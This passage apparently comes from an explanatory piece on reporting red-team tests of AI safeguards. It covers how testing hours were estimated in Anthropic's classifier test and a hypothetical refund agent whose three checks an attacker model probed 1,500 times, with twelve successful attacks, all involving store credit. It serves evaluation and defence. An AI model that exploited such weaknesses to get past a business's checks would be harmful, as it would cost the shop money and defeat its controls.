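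The hours people spend testing can be hard to establish afterwards. For Anthropic's first test of its classifiers, Sharma and colleagues estimated them by dividing participants' activity into short periods and counting those in which somebody sent a query. They chose the period length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, though participants may have overstated them.

For the refund agent, the developer might report that an attacker model made 500 attempts against each of the three checks, with the written policy but no access to the agent's internals. Twelve of the 1,500 attempts (0.8 per cent) succeeded, and all involved store credit. If each check counts as a scenario, coverage was one in three. The shop would then know to fix the store-credit rule first, which it couldn't have learned from the overall success rate alone.
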